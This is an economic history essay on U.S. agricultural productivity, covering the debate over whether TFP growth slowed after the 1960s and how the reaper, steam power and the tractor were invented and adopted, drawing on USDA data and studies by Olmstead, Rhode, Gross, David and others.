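The published figures for labor, which are needed to calculate output per unit of labor, are inconsistent. USDA's text puts the fall in labor at 76 percent, but a decline of 1.73 percent a year for 75 years comes to 73 percent, and the rates for the twelve periods add up to 72 percent. The 76 percent figure was probably carried over from an earlier estimate, since Wang and colleagues gave the same figure in 2024 for 1948 to 2021, along with identical figures for land and intermediate inputs. The yearly rates are the better guide, and they imply that output per unit of labor rose about 11.4 times.

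The rise is larger without the adjustment for labor quality. According to USDA estimates reported by News Dakota, a regional news site, output per worker grew 16-fold and output per hour 17-fold between 1948 and 2017. Part of the hourly gain came from a better-educated workforce, and the adjusted figure counts that education as extra labor.

Most of the elevenfold rise in output per unit of labor came before 1990. By the rates in the table, it grew by about 4.5 percent a year until then and by 1.7 percent a year since. Land per unit of labor grew by about 2.2 percent a year before 1990 and by only 0.1 percent since, so this source of growth largely disappeared. This is partly because the labor measure is adjusted for quality. Hours of farm work kept falling slowly for most of the period after 1990, but rising measured quality offset much of the decline.

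### Did productivity growth slow?

Alston and Pardey began to argue in the 2000s that the rapid productivity growth of the postwar decades was over. USDA economists disagreed, and as late as 2015 they found "no evidence of a long-run productivity slowdown" (quoted by Alston and colleagues).

The USDA side rightly criticized the usual test, which compares average growth before and after a chosen year, such as 1990. In *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang (2012) objected that researchers tend to choose the year because the data already look different there, so the test can find a break where none exists. They instead used tests that search for the break dates. In the published version, Ball and colleagues (2013) found a slower trend from 1974 and a one-time upward jump in 1985. Growth slowed only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.56 percent a year, according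 to a passage from the study that Lusk quotes in *Are US Farmers More or Less Productive Than They Once Were?* After 35 years, a difference that size leaves productivity only about 5 percent below its old path.

But the USDA series starts in 1948, when the surge was about to begin or already under way. To see a surge, one needs the slower decades that came before it. The Minnesota group therefore fitted a curve to the whole period from 1910:

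$$\ln TFP = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 T^2 + b_3 T^3$$

Here $T$ is the number of years since the start of the series. If TFP grew at a constant rate, its logarithm would follow a straight line, and $b_2$ and $b_3$ would be zero. If growth sped up and then slowed, $b_2$ would be positive and $b_3$ negative, and growth would be fastest at $T = -b_2/(3b_3)$.

The data are clearly inconsistent with a constant rate of productivity growth. Alston and colleagues estimate that TFP growth peaked in 1962, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1961 to 1964. Growth in output per unit of labor peaked in 1960, and growth in the yields of wheat, corn, oats and rice peaked in 1962 or 1963. *A Century of U.S. Farm Productivity Growth* (Andersen, Alston and colleagues, 2018) also reports sizable slowdowns using several other measures.

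The dates are less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. A cubic curve allows only one turning point in growth, so the intervals depend on the assumption of a single smooth surge. The fitted curve also implies that growth will eventually turn negative, so it is useful only for describing the past. In a separate test on state data, TFP growth averaged 2.02 percent a year up to 1990 and 0.73 percent afterward. That is a large drop, but the 48 states share the same markets and often the same weather, so they are not independent cases.

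More recent USDA data have mostly supported the Minnesota side. In 2022, USDA economists themselves published *U.S. Agricultural Output Has Grown Slower in Response to Stagnant Productivity Growth*. In the June 2026 figures, TFP grew about 1.66 percent a year from 1948 to 1990 and 1.09 percent a year since. Between 2000 and 2019 it averaged only 0.45 percent. For 1990 to 2007, which both series cover, the USDA figure is now 1.0 percent a year, slightly below Minnesota's 1.16.

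The best evidence for a recovery is TFP growth of 3.19 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, but that is only four years, and growth in this series varies widely over short periods. It averaged 0.48 percent a year in 1973–1979 and 4.36 percent in 1979–1981. Policy caused some of this variation. The government paid farmers to keep 60 million acres idle in 1972 and none in 1974, and input use rose quickly as farmers expanded. From 2007 to 2023, TFP growth averaged about 1.18 percent a year. This is very close to the Minnesota figure for 1990 to 2007 and fits Pardey and Alston's view that growth has returned to a normal rate after an exceptional period.

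The adjustment for labor quality may also explain part of the recent jump. In the 2024 edition of the USDA accounts, improving labor quality added 0.58 percentage points a year to output growth from 2007 to 2019, and declining quality subtracted 1.72 points a year from 2019 to 2021. Labor makes up less than 30 percent of farm costs in the Minnesota data, so the later decline implies that the quality of an average hour of work fell by more than 5 percent a year. Workers' actual skills hardly change that fast. The adjustment makes both the slump and the recovery look sharper. Without it, TFP growth would have been about 1.3 percent a year instead of 0.7 in 2007–2019, and about 3.9 percent instead of 5.6 in 2019–2021.

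USDA also revises its figures substantially. In *Productivity growth still the major driver in growing U.S. agricultural output*, Wang, Ball and colleagues reported growth of 0.6 percent a year for 2000–2007 and a rebound to 1.45 percent for 2007–2013. Later editions of the data changed the 2000–2007 figure to 0.82 percent and then to 0.34 percent, and little of the rebound is visible in the current average for 2007–2019. Revisions could also shrink the newest jump. The USDA Economic Research Service plans its next national update for the end of 2027.

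### Research spending

Pardey and Alston give three explanations for the surge and the slowdown, and the first is research. The standard models of farm research assume that TFP grows in proportion to the stock of useful knowledge, so in these models a surge in productivity requires an earlier surge in research.

Pardey and Alston's 35-year version of the stock grew more slowly in each period, by 5.8 percent a year in the 1930s, 4.8 percent in the 1940s, 3.6 percent from 1950 to 1990, and 2.0 percent from 1990 to 2007. During the surge, TFP grew about 0.59 percent for each 1 percent of growth in the stock. At that ratio, TFP should have grown by 1.2 percent a year after 1990, which is almost exactly its actual rate. But it should also have grown by 3.4 percent a year in the 1930s and 2.8 percent in the 1940s, about twice the actual rates of 1.7 and 1.5 percent.

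So research spending could explain why growth slowed, but not why it had sped up. The full research stock also fits the date of the slowdown better than a simple 20-year lag does, because its growth was already weakening in the 1980s. But economists chose the lags to match much the same productivity data, which makes the good fit after 1990 weaker evidence than it seems and the poor fit before 1950 more telling.

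The test has two limitations. It holds the lags fixed for a whole century, though both research and farming changed greatly in that time. The stock also includes only public research, even though companies spent about as much as the government on agricultural research in 1950 and more than twice as much by 2014.

### Waves of new technology

The second explanation is that several technologies overlapped. Farmers took up tractors and combines (machines that cut and thresh grain in one pass), then hybrid corn, synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, and later short-stemmed wheat and rice. Each took decades to spread. If their effects coincided in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, TFP would have grown unusually fast until the last big gains were complete. Digital tools came later and have spread slowly.

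Pardey and Alston looked for a matching surge in adoption, with mixed results. The share of farms with tractors and the share of corn land planted with hybrids both grew fastest between 1920 and 1940, before the surge. The share of crop farms with combines or hay balers grew fastest between 1940 and 1980.

These growth rates make adoption look earlier than it was. A rise from 1 percent of farms to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 40 percent to 80, though the second has a far larger effect on national output. Pardey and Alston also point out that a farmer can own a machine without getting its full benefit, because a tractor pays off best on a larger farm.

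Crop yields are the best evidence for this explanation. Yields of the main grains rose sharply at the same time as TFP, and neither tractors nor larger farms would obviously have caused the increase. Better varieties, fertilizer and pesticides are more likely causes.

### Fewer and larger farms

By the middle of the century, American farming had more people than it needed with its new machines, and many of them earned very little, which economists called "the farm problem". The number of farms fell from 6.8 million in 1935 to 2.1 million in 2012, and the share of farmland in farms of more than 1,000 acres rose from 23 percent in 1920 to 70 percent in 2012. Pardey and Alston's third explanation for the surge is that this consolidation let farms achieve the gains that machines had made possible years earlier.

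Suppose three neighboring farms each have a tractor that could work all three. Each farm uses $10,000 of land, $10,000 of the farmer's labor and a $5,000 tractor per year, for a total of $75,000 across the three. Two of the farmers then take jobs in town and sell their tractors, and the third works all the land. The harvest is the same but now costs $45,000, so TFP has risen by two-thirds. The gain required no new invention that year, and the tractors may have been there for a decade. It cannot happen again unless a new machine lets one farmer work even more land.

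Using the same kind of cubic curve, Pardey and Alston estimate that the number of farms fell fastest in 1959, only three years before the estimated peak in TFP growth. They suggest that such a surge in productivity growth may be part of any country's move from an agrarian to an industrial economy. If so, American farming is unlikely to have another on that scale.

Farm consolidation never really stopped, which counts against the idea that its end caused the slowdown. Average farm size has hardly changed since 1980, but only because very small farms multiplied along with very large ones. A better measure is the farm size above which half of all land, or half of all animals, is found. That size grew by 3.0 to 3.6 percent a year in four groups of commodities between 1987 and 2017, according to work by James MacDonald that Pardey and Alston cite. Consolidation may matter less than it used to.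 Labor fell from more than 42 percent of farm costs in 1949 to less than 30 percent in 2007, so the same percentage cut in labor now saves a smaller share of costs.

Consolidation and new technology both seem necessary to explain the surge. Consolidation accounts for the delay between the arrival of tractors and the peak in productivity growth, and new varieties and chemicals account for the yields. Consolidation is hard to separate from technology, because machines made large farms profitable and larger farms made machines worth buying. In the growth models' terms, larger farms were a necessary complementary innovation to the tractor.

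### The limits of timing as evidence

All of these arguments rest on timing, and American farming had only one productivity surge. Many things rose and fell around 1960, and we cannot tell from a national series which of them mattered. For example, higher factory wages drew people off farms and gave the remaining farmers a reason to buy machines, so industrial growth may have caused part of what looks like the tractor's effect.

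The same problem makes the larger question about general-purpose technologies hard to answer, because TFP combines the effects of all inventions in a single number. The 20-year gap between the surges in industry and farming could mean that the combustion engine and electricity took longer to transform farms than factories. It could also be a coincidence, if hybrid corn and other inventions specific to farming caused much of the farm surge.

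Some of the surge may not have been real. Pardey and Alston note that the statistics omit the harm that pesticides did and the natural resources that farms used up, and so overstate the gains of the postwar decades. Later rules against some of these practices lowered measured productivity, even where the rules benefited the public. Pardey and Alston do not estimate the size of either effect.

Pardey and Alston estimate that farm numbers fell fastest between 1956 and 1964 in every part of the country, so regional differences in when farms consolidated are unlikely to help separate the causes.

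## How farm machines were invented and adopted

Histories of single machines are more informative than national totals, which combine the effects of every invention. The histories record what each machine could do, when farmers bought it and what else had to exist before it was worth buying. The historian Wayne Rasmussen, whom Pardey and Alston quote, saw two revolutions in American farming. Around the time of the Civil War, animals took over work that people had done by hand, and after the Second World War, engines replaced the animals.

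Most of the dates in the table come from White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

| Machine | What it does | Available from | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Cuts standing grain | 1833–1834 | Large sales from the mid-1850s |
| Steam traction engine | Drives threshers, pulls plows | 1870s | Under 2,000 built a year in the 1890s, around 4,000 a year after 1900 |
| Combine | Cuts and threshes grain in one pass | 1880s | Horse-drawn on some large western farms, then behind tractors in the Midwest in the 1930s and 1940s |
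| Gasoline tractor | Pulls and powers other machines | 1902 | 4 percent of farms in 1920, 23 percent in 1940, 72 percent in 1959 |
| Corn picker | Harvests corn | 1920s | About 10 percent of Iowa farms by 1940 |
| Cotton picker | Harvests cotton | After the Second World War | Worked best in dry west Texas, and cotton growing moved west |

Every machine in the table took decades to spread or to reach a form that most farmers could use. Economists have argued about the reasons since the 1960s, beginning with the reaper.

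### When a reaper was worth buying

Before the reaper, farmers cut wheat with a cradle, a scythe with a frame that catches the stalks. Two acres was a fair day's work for one man, according to a USDA bulletin, and a second worker bound what he cut. Overripe wheat drops its grain, so the number of workers available at harvest limited how much a farmer could plant. Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers bought few for twenty years. Sales surged in the mid-1850s. The usual explanation, according to a Richmond Fed article, was that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and raised the price of wheat.

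In 1966 the economic historian Paul David offered another explanation. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year however much it cuts, while the wages it saves grow with every acre. So there is a threshold, a wheat acreage below which the machine loses money:

$$S^* = \frac{c}{L \times w}$$

Here $c$ is the yearly cost of the reaper, $L$ is the number of days of work it saves per acre, and $w$ is the daily wage.

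Suppose a reaper costs 120 dollars and lasts ten years. It loses 12 dollars of value a year, and 6 percent interest on the average sum invested in it, 60 dollars, adds 3.60, so the annual cost $c$ is 15.60 dollars. A man with a cradle needs half a day to cut an acre. A reaper that cuts ten acres a day with a crew of two needs a fifth of a day's work per acre, so the labor saved per acre, $L$, is 0.3 days. (The example assumes binding takes as long as before and ignores the cost of the horses.) At a wage of 1.30 dollars a day, the reaper saves 39 cents an acre and covers its annual cost at 40 acres of wheat a year. If wages rise by a fifth, the threshold falls to about 33 acres.

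David's own estimates appear in *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned paper on early reaper sales. At the start of the 1850s, the threshold was 46 acres of wheat, 21 acres more than the average farm grew. By the middle of the decade, the gap had shrunk to 5 acres because farms were growing more wheat and labor had become more expensive relative to reapers. Since many farms are larger than the average, a large number would have crossed the threshold within a few years. The formula does not include the price of wheat, so in this model the Crimean War could have affected adoption only by leading farmers to plant more or by raising wages.

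Alan Olmstead replied in 1975 that farmers did not have to buy a reaper alone to use one. In a sample of McCormick's sales records from the 1850s, he found that a quarter of the purchases listed two names, usually with different surnames. For some Midwestern agents, the share was nearly 40 percent. He argued that unrecorded sharing and hiring were even more common. Two neighbors with 20 acres of wheat each could together reach the example's threshold. Farmers could also hire a reaper for 50 to 75 cents an acre, according to a comment from 1852. If that fee included the crew, hiring saved half a day of cradling per acre, worth 65 cents at the example's wage, so it could roughly pay for itself on a farm of any size.

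Olmstead also objected that the reaper of the 1850s was much better than that of the 1830s, so low early sales may reflect poor machines. He added that acreage was partly a result of adoption, since a farmer who had bought a reaper had good reason to plant more wheat.

Later research mostly supported David. *Beyond the Threshold* (1995) used a large new dataset and found a surprising number of small farmers among early buyers. It credited local markets for reaper services with speeding the spread. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, kept David's framework but added the full range of farm sizes. In Ontario between 1850 and 1870, better reaper design explained the largest part of the reaper's spread, followed by larger scale and then by changes in wages and prices. The cost of a machine does have to be spread over enough acres, as David argued, but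 those acres can belong to several farmers.

### Why steam stayed out of the fields

Steam engines were driving mills, ships and trains long before 1900. They also worked on farms for jobs that stayed in one place, such as threshing, which separates grain from straw. A crew could park an engine beside the thresher and connect the two with a belt. A thresher cost 500 to 1,000 dollars in 1869 and needed nine workers, so traveling crews took the machines from farm to farm, and few farmers needed to own the equipment. The crews charged about five cents a bushel. At that rate, a 500-dollar thresher had to process 10,000 bushels, the crop of about 500 acres, to bring in its purchase price.

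Field work was different because the engine had to move across soft ground. A steam traction engine weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water. According to White, it tended to sink into all but the driest soils, was mechanically complex, and could explode. It also cost far more than a small farmer could afford.

Even a farmer who could afford steam saved little with it. The essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common* points out that horses still had to pull most of the other machinery. The farmer therefore had to keep paying for their feed and care. As a result, steam power on farms grew much more slowly than animal power in the late nineteenth century.

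The internal combustion engine burns its fuel inside the cylinder and needs no boiler, so a machine built around it can be much lighter than a steam-powered one. But the first gasoline tractors, in 1902, were modeled on steam engines and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. For the next fifteen years, most farmers could not use gasoline tractors. By the time Henry Ford introduced the Fordson in 1917, typical weights had fallen to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and prices to less than 1,000 dollars. In 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from 625 dollars to 395.

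Steam may still have helped to mechanize farming indirectly, through the railroads. Shipping a McCormick reaper from Chicago cost $10 within Illinois and up to $55 to the eastern states, when the reaper itself sold for little more than $100. Reaper sales in Iowa rose sharply when railroads reached much of the state in the late 1850s. The railroads also carried wheat to market, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from cheaper shipping of reapers.

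### What the tractor still needed

The Fordson was good at plowing, which takes about 60 percent of the power that a wheat crop needs in a year. It was much less useful for growing corn or cotton. These are row crops, which have to be weeded between the rows as they grow. The Fordson sat too low and its wheels were in the wrong place, so it would have crushed the plants.

Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops. According to the study, five or six horses could run a whole corn farm, and the jobs that the tractor could not do still required four to six. Buying a tractor would therefore have let the farmer sell one or two horses at most.

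Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time over about twenty years:

- **Air and oil filters** kept dust out of the engine. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without good air filters his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.
- **The power take-off**, which International Harvester offered from 1922, is a shaft that carries power from the engine straight to the machine behind the tractor. Before that, towed machines drew their power from a wheel rolling over the ground.
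- **The row-crop design** arrived with International Harvester's Farmall, on general sale from 1925. It stood high enough to pass over growing plants and had adjustable wheels that fit between the rows.
- **The power lift** of 1927 raised the plow or cultivator at the end of each row. Farmers had been doing this by hand at every turn.
- **Rubber tires**, from 1932, reduced vibration, let the tractor haul loads on roads and raised its pulling efficiency by as much as half in some uses. Within six years, 95 percent of new tractors had them.
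- **Diesel engines**, in the 1930s, ran on cheaper fuel.
- **The three-point hitch**, a hydraulic system that Harry Ferguson developed over almost twenty years and Ford began selling in the late 1930s, kept the plow level on uneven ground.

Other companies then redesigned farm equipment to suit the tractor. Work on mechanical corn and cotton harvesters followed the Farmall, and the three-point hitch led to new tanks, pumps and spray booms for fertilizer and pesticides. In the terms of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better tractor raised the return to inventing equipment for it.

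The row-crop tractor was also nearly an example of their warning that firms invest "too little, too late". Manufacturers knew by the end of the 1910s that corn farmers wanted such a machine, but Ford had no program to build one. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop paying for theirs, and it survived only on special funds that the company's president had set aside. Gross argues that firms underinvested because part of the benefit would go to farmers and other equipment makers. That may be so, but the project was also costly and had made little progress, and a company might cancel such a project even if it expected to keep all the gains.

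### How slow was the tractor?

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) has the best figures on the tractor's spread. The northern plains column covers the census region from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, and the Deep South column covers Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky.

| Year | Farms with a tractor, U.S. | Northern plains | Deep South | Tractors' share of farm pulling power, U.S. |
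|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% | 87.7% |
| 1959 (power: 1960) | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 96.6% |

Tractor adoption looks much slower when measured by the share of farms that had one than by the share of power tractors supplied. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors already supplied nearly two-thirds of the power for pulling, because large farms bought them first and a tractor is far stronger than a team of horses.

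How closely the tractor's spread matches the productivity surge that peaked around 1962 depends on the measure used. More than two-thirds of the spread across farms between 1920 and 1959 came after 1940, shortly before the peak, but most of the increase in tractors' share of farm power came before 1940. Total farm power was also growing, however, and the pulling power of tractors more than tripled between 1940 and 1960. So farmers were still adding a great deal of machine power during the surge, even though tractors had already replaced horses for most heavy work.

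### Farm size, credit and the price of horses

Several economists applied David's threshold to the tractor. Sally Clarke calculated in 1991 that a tractor paid on Corn Belt farms of 100 acres or more in 1929, yet about half the farms above that size had none. She concluded that farmers lacked credit and that government farm programs removed this obstacle in the 1930s. Gross cites a strong counterargument from White's earlier work. Around 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25 percent had a tractor, and many farmers had paid cash for the car, so lack of money can't be the main reason they did not buy tractors.

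Olmstead and Rhode think that the threshold method is unreliable. Studies usually find only small cost differences between horses and tractors, so a slight change in an assumed price changes the threshold a lot. Farm size could also change. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. As with the reaper, owners also worked for their neighbors. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of the tractors did some work for hire.

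To separate cause from effect, Olmstead and Rhode estimated two equations together on state data from 1920 to 1959, one for tractor adoption and one for cropland per farm. They found that tractor adoption and farm size each increased the other. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (the ratio of farms with one to farms without) by about 8 percent.

Yet farm size explained only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread, measured by the logarithm of those odds. Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages explained another 22 percent. The rest came from nationwide changes over time, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute partly to better tractors and the spread of information. Like TFP, this remainder includes everything the equation leaves out, so it is only weak evidence about tractor quality.

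Their more original argument is that the tractor made its own competitor, the horse, cheaper. A horse is a long-lived asset, and when tractors reduced the demand for horses, the price of horses fell. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors freed land that had been used to grow it. A farmer who already owned healthy horses had little to gain by selling them and good reason to work them until they died.

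Breeders had more reason to give up on horses than farmers did. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10 percent fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one cut the share of colts among horses by about 7 to 9 percent. The number of registered breeding males in six major states fell by two-thirds in the decade after 1915, and the average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new pulling power, except in the worst years of the Depression. People investing in farm power had chosen the tractor about twenty-five years before most farms had one.

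The same argument helps explain the South. Horse prices there halved between 1920 and 1925 because northern farms and cities needed fewer horses, even though almost no southern farm had a tractor at the time. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to southern markets.

### Better tractors and higher wages

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), deny that farmers were slow to adopt the tractor. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of tractor, horse, labor or land, with no credit limits, thresholds or need to learn. Each year they choose the cheapest mix of inputs at the actual prices. If the model reproduces the real path of adoption, then only prices and the quality of the machines held farmers back.

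The model closely reproduces the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, for two reasons. First, tractors kept getting better. An index built from their technical features more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the inflation-adjusted price of an average tractor rose only modestly. Second, horses need a lot of human work, so the cost of using them depends on wages. Real farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, which made horses cheap to use, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made them expensive.

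Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model with one factor at a time held at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s than there were. With tractor quality fixed, it predicts far too few in every decade. Fixing the price of horses makes almost no difference, because the purchase price is a small part of the cost of using a horse.

That last experiment tests only part of Olmstead and Rhode's argument, although its result appears to contradict them. They held that tractors lowered the price of feed, the main expense of keeping a horse, as well as the price of horses. The experiment as described changes only the price of horses. Even an experiment that changed both prices would not rule out their evidence on breeding, which is about when people stopped investing in horses.

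The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because overall productivity in the model is set each year to match actual farm output, and the parameters come partly from the same tractor and horse numbers that the model then explains. The model also predicts too steep a fall in the number of horses after 1940. More importantly, it takes the improvement of tractors as given, so it can show that farmers were right to wait for a better tractor but can't explain why that tractor took so long to arrive.

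### A widening range of tasks

Gross argues that a tractor's quality should be judged by the range of jobs it could do, not by a single number. A 1925 tractor worked well on a wheat farm but poorly on a corn farm. If Gross is right, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and reached the corn counties only after the Farmall was introduced.

He tested this on about 1,000 Midwestern counties by comparing growth in tractor ownership with the crops each county grew in 1925. Between 1925 and 1930, ownership rose by 0.4 percentage points more for every additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, so a county with half its land in wheat would have gained 20 points more than one with none. The share of land in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. Over the same years, manufacturers switched designs. The older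 type made up 91 percent of the tractors the four main companies built from 1917 to 1932, and the row-crop type made up more than 85 percent from 1933 to 1940.

The result holds when Gross accounts for farm size, credit conditions, the number of horses, distance to dealers and government relief. Mechanical corn pickers can't explain it either, since the share of Iowa farms with a tractor rose from 29 to 55 percent in the 1930s, while only a tenth of farms had a corn picker by 1940. Gross also gives some weight to the newer tractor models in corn counties in 1940, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any tractor a farmer bought after 1933 was of the new type. The 1922 study of what the old tractors could and could not do is better evidence.

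Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930, but the difference would have been small by 1940. Design limits therefore delayed the tractor in the Midwest by roughly a decade, and wages, the Depression and the lifespan of horses must explain much of what followed.

Cotton growers in most of the South had little reason to buy even a suitable tractor. Until the mechanical cotton picker arrived, they needed a large workforce at harvest, which landowners secured with year-long contracts for tenants and sharecroppers. These workers lived on the land and did the other work as well, so a tractor would have replaced labor that the owner had to keep anyway. Cotton farmers in Texas and Oklahoma could hire migrant pickers for the harvest alone, and they began using tractors in the late 1920s.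 The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose work Gross relies on here, suspected that the plantation system also delayed the mechanical picker by weakening demand for it.

### Is the tractor a general-purpose technology?

The three usual criteria give a mixed answer for the tractor and a clear one for its engine.

| Criterion | Tractor | Internal combustion engine |
|---|---|---|
| Many sectors use it | Mostly farming, with some use in construction | Yes: cars, trucks, farm machines, pumps |
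| It prompts further inventions where people use it | Yes: pulled combines, corn pickers, sprayers | Yes, including the tractor |
| The core technology keeps improving | Quickly until about 1938, then mainly in size and power | Yes: lighter engines, then diesel |

*What steam power and generative AI have in common* calls the tractor a "general-purpose power supply", and manufacturers sold the Farmall as a general-purpose tractor. Both phrases refer to the tractor's variety of uses within farming. Gross applies a version of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model to the tractor, treating wheat and corn growing as separate industries that use it. This describes the machine's development well. But if different crops count as different sectors, many specialized machines also count as general-purpose technologies, and the claim that growth depends on such technologies means much less. Steckel and White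 put the tractor's benefits at as much as 8.6 percent of national output in 1954, but this doesn't show that it was a general-purpose technology, because a technology can have a large economic effect without being used across many sectors.

The tractor is better described as one sector's application of a general-purpose technology, the internal combustion engine. Farmers were already using small stationary engines to pump water and churn butter before they owned tractors. USDA estimated that by 1944 cars and trucks were saving farms 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel a year. Its estimate for tractors was 1.7 billion hours, including time that farmers no longer spent caring for horses.

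White judges that neither horses nor steam could have powered combines and mechanical pickers efficiently, so without the internal combustion engine, mechanization might have stopped with the horse-drawn reaper. On this reading, twentieth-century mechanization gives some support to the view that growth depends on general-purpose technologies. The reaper is evidence against that view, since it was a single-purpose machine pulled by horses and it considerably reduced the labor of harvesting.

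The support is also limited because much of the necessary invention was specific to farming. Apart from Ford, the companies that succeeded in tractors came from the farm equipment business, not the car business. Olmstead and Rhode infer that equipment makers found it easier to learn about engines than car makers did to learn about farms. Wheat and corn farmers could buy the same engine in 1925, but it was worth much more to the wheat farmers because someone had already built a machine suited to their crop around it.

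The engine's share of the gain therefore can't be determined exactly, because when two inventions are each of little use without the other, the gain comes from having both. Olmstead and Rhode had the same problem when they tried to separate the tractor's labor savings from those of the combine and the corn picker, and they called the division "somewhat arbitrary".

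## Studies that isolate what machines contributed

Machines spread across American farms while seed and fertilizer were improving and wages were rising, so a national trend can't show how much of the productivity gain came from machines. Machines and improved seed even spread in a similar pattern. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960) found that adoption of hybrid corn followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, rising slowly at first, fastest near the midpoint, and then slowly again. Adoption of combines, corn pickers and balers followed the same curve.

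Some economists have tried to separate the causes by calculating the effect of changing one factor at a time. Others have looked for places where farm labor suddenly became scarce for reasons that had little to do with machines.

### Machines and the grain harvest

Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, compared the work that went into a bushel of grain in 1839 and in 1907–11. For wheat it fell from 3.17 hours to 0.76, so an hour of work produced 4.17 times as much. Over the same period farmers got new machines, yields changed, and most grain growing moved west. Parker and Klein put all three into one formula:

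$$\text{hours per bushel} = \sum_r v_r \left( \frac{a_r + b_r}{y_r} + c_r \right)$$

For each region $r$, $v$ is its share of national output, $a$ is the hours per acre spent plowing and sowing, $b$ is the hours per acre spent harvesting, $y$ is the yield in bushels per acre, and $c$ is the hours needed to thresh a bushel. Machines lower $a$, $b$ and $c$. Better seed and soil management raise $y$, and westward movement changes $v$.

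In the Northeast in 1839, an acre of wheat took 19.1 hours of work before the harvest and 15 hours at harvest. It yielded 14.5 bushels, and each bushel took 0.73 hours to thresh. A bushel therefore took 34.1 / 14.5 + 0.73, or 3.08 hours. In 1907–11, an acre took 14.6 hours of work before and during the harvest, and each bushel took 0.19 hours to thresh. At the 1839 yield, a bushel would have taken 14.6 / 14.5 + 0.19, or 1.20 hours.

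Repeating this for every region and combination gives the national results in the table.

| Output per hour of work in 1907–11 (1839 = 100) if only these had changed | Wheat | Oats | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 118 | 106 | 119 |
| Regions | 109 | 123 | 130 |
| Machines | 246 | 186 | 227 |
| Machines and regions | 377 | 372 | 330 |
| All three | 417 | 363 | 365 |

Machines clearly mattered most, but their share depends on the order of the calculation. Of the 317-point gain in wheat, machines account for 146 points (46 percent) if they are counted first and 299 points (94 percent) if they are counted last, after the changes in yields and regions. Parker and Klein averaged over the possible combinations and counted joint effects separately. They attribute 60 percent of the gain in wheat, 51 percent in oats and 56 percent in corn to machines alone. The joint effect of machines and westward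 movement accounts for another 16, 23 and 12 percent, because the new equipment for plowing and planting saved more labor in the West.

Reapers and threshers, alone or combined with other equipment, produced more than 80 percent of the machines' effect in wheat and oats. In corn, nearly all the labor savings came before the harvest, mainly because farmers stopped weeding with hoes.

These results show that special-purpose, mostly horse-drawn machines could sustain productivity growth, even if steam threshers and railroads helped. Output per hour in wheat grew by about 2 percent a year for seventy years. Output per unit of labor in American farming as a whole grew at a similar rate, 2.16 percent a year, from 1910 to 1950, when tractors were replacing horses.

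Much of the early labor data in the calculation comes from prize reports to farm societies and from plantation records, which may not represent ordinary farms. Parker and Klein also left out capital, including the cost of the reaper, because they thought the figures too uncertain, so they measured labor productivity rather than TFP.

The corn result also depends more on the starting yield than Parker and Klein suggest. They concluded that using higher starting yields hardly changed their results, but for corn it lowers the total index from 365 to 262. The index for machines alone stays at 226, so the importance of machines is better established than the size of the overall gain.

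### What kept wheat yields from falling

American wheat yields grew by only about 0.15 percent a year between 1866 and 1939. In *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds*, Olmstead and Rhode (2002) argue that yields would have fallen sharply if farmers and breeders had not kept changing what they planted and how they planted it. Pests, diseases and weeds were getting worse, and wheat was moving onto drier and colder land. Olmstead and Rhode therefore reject the conclusion most economists had drawn from the slow growth, that biological innovation contributed little before 1939.

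In 1858 John Klippart, an official of the Ohio State Board of Agriculture, predicted in a 700-page book on wheat that commercial wheat growing would never extend much beyond Ohio, Pennsylvania and western New York. He knew about the reaper and the thresher, but he did not foresee new wheat varieties, many of them from abroad, that could survive on the northern prairies and the Great Plains. By 1909 the center of production had moved more than 800 miles west, and areas that had grown almost no wheat in 1839 produced 64 percent of the crop.

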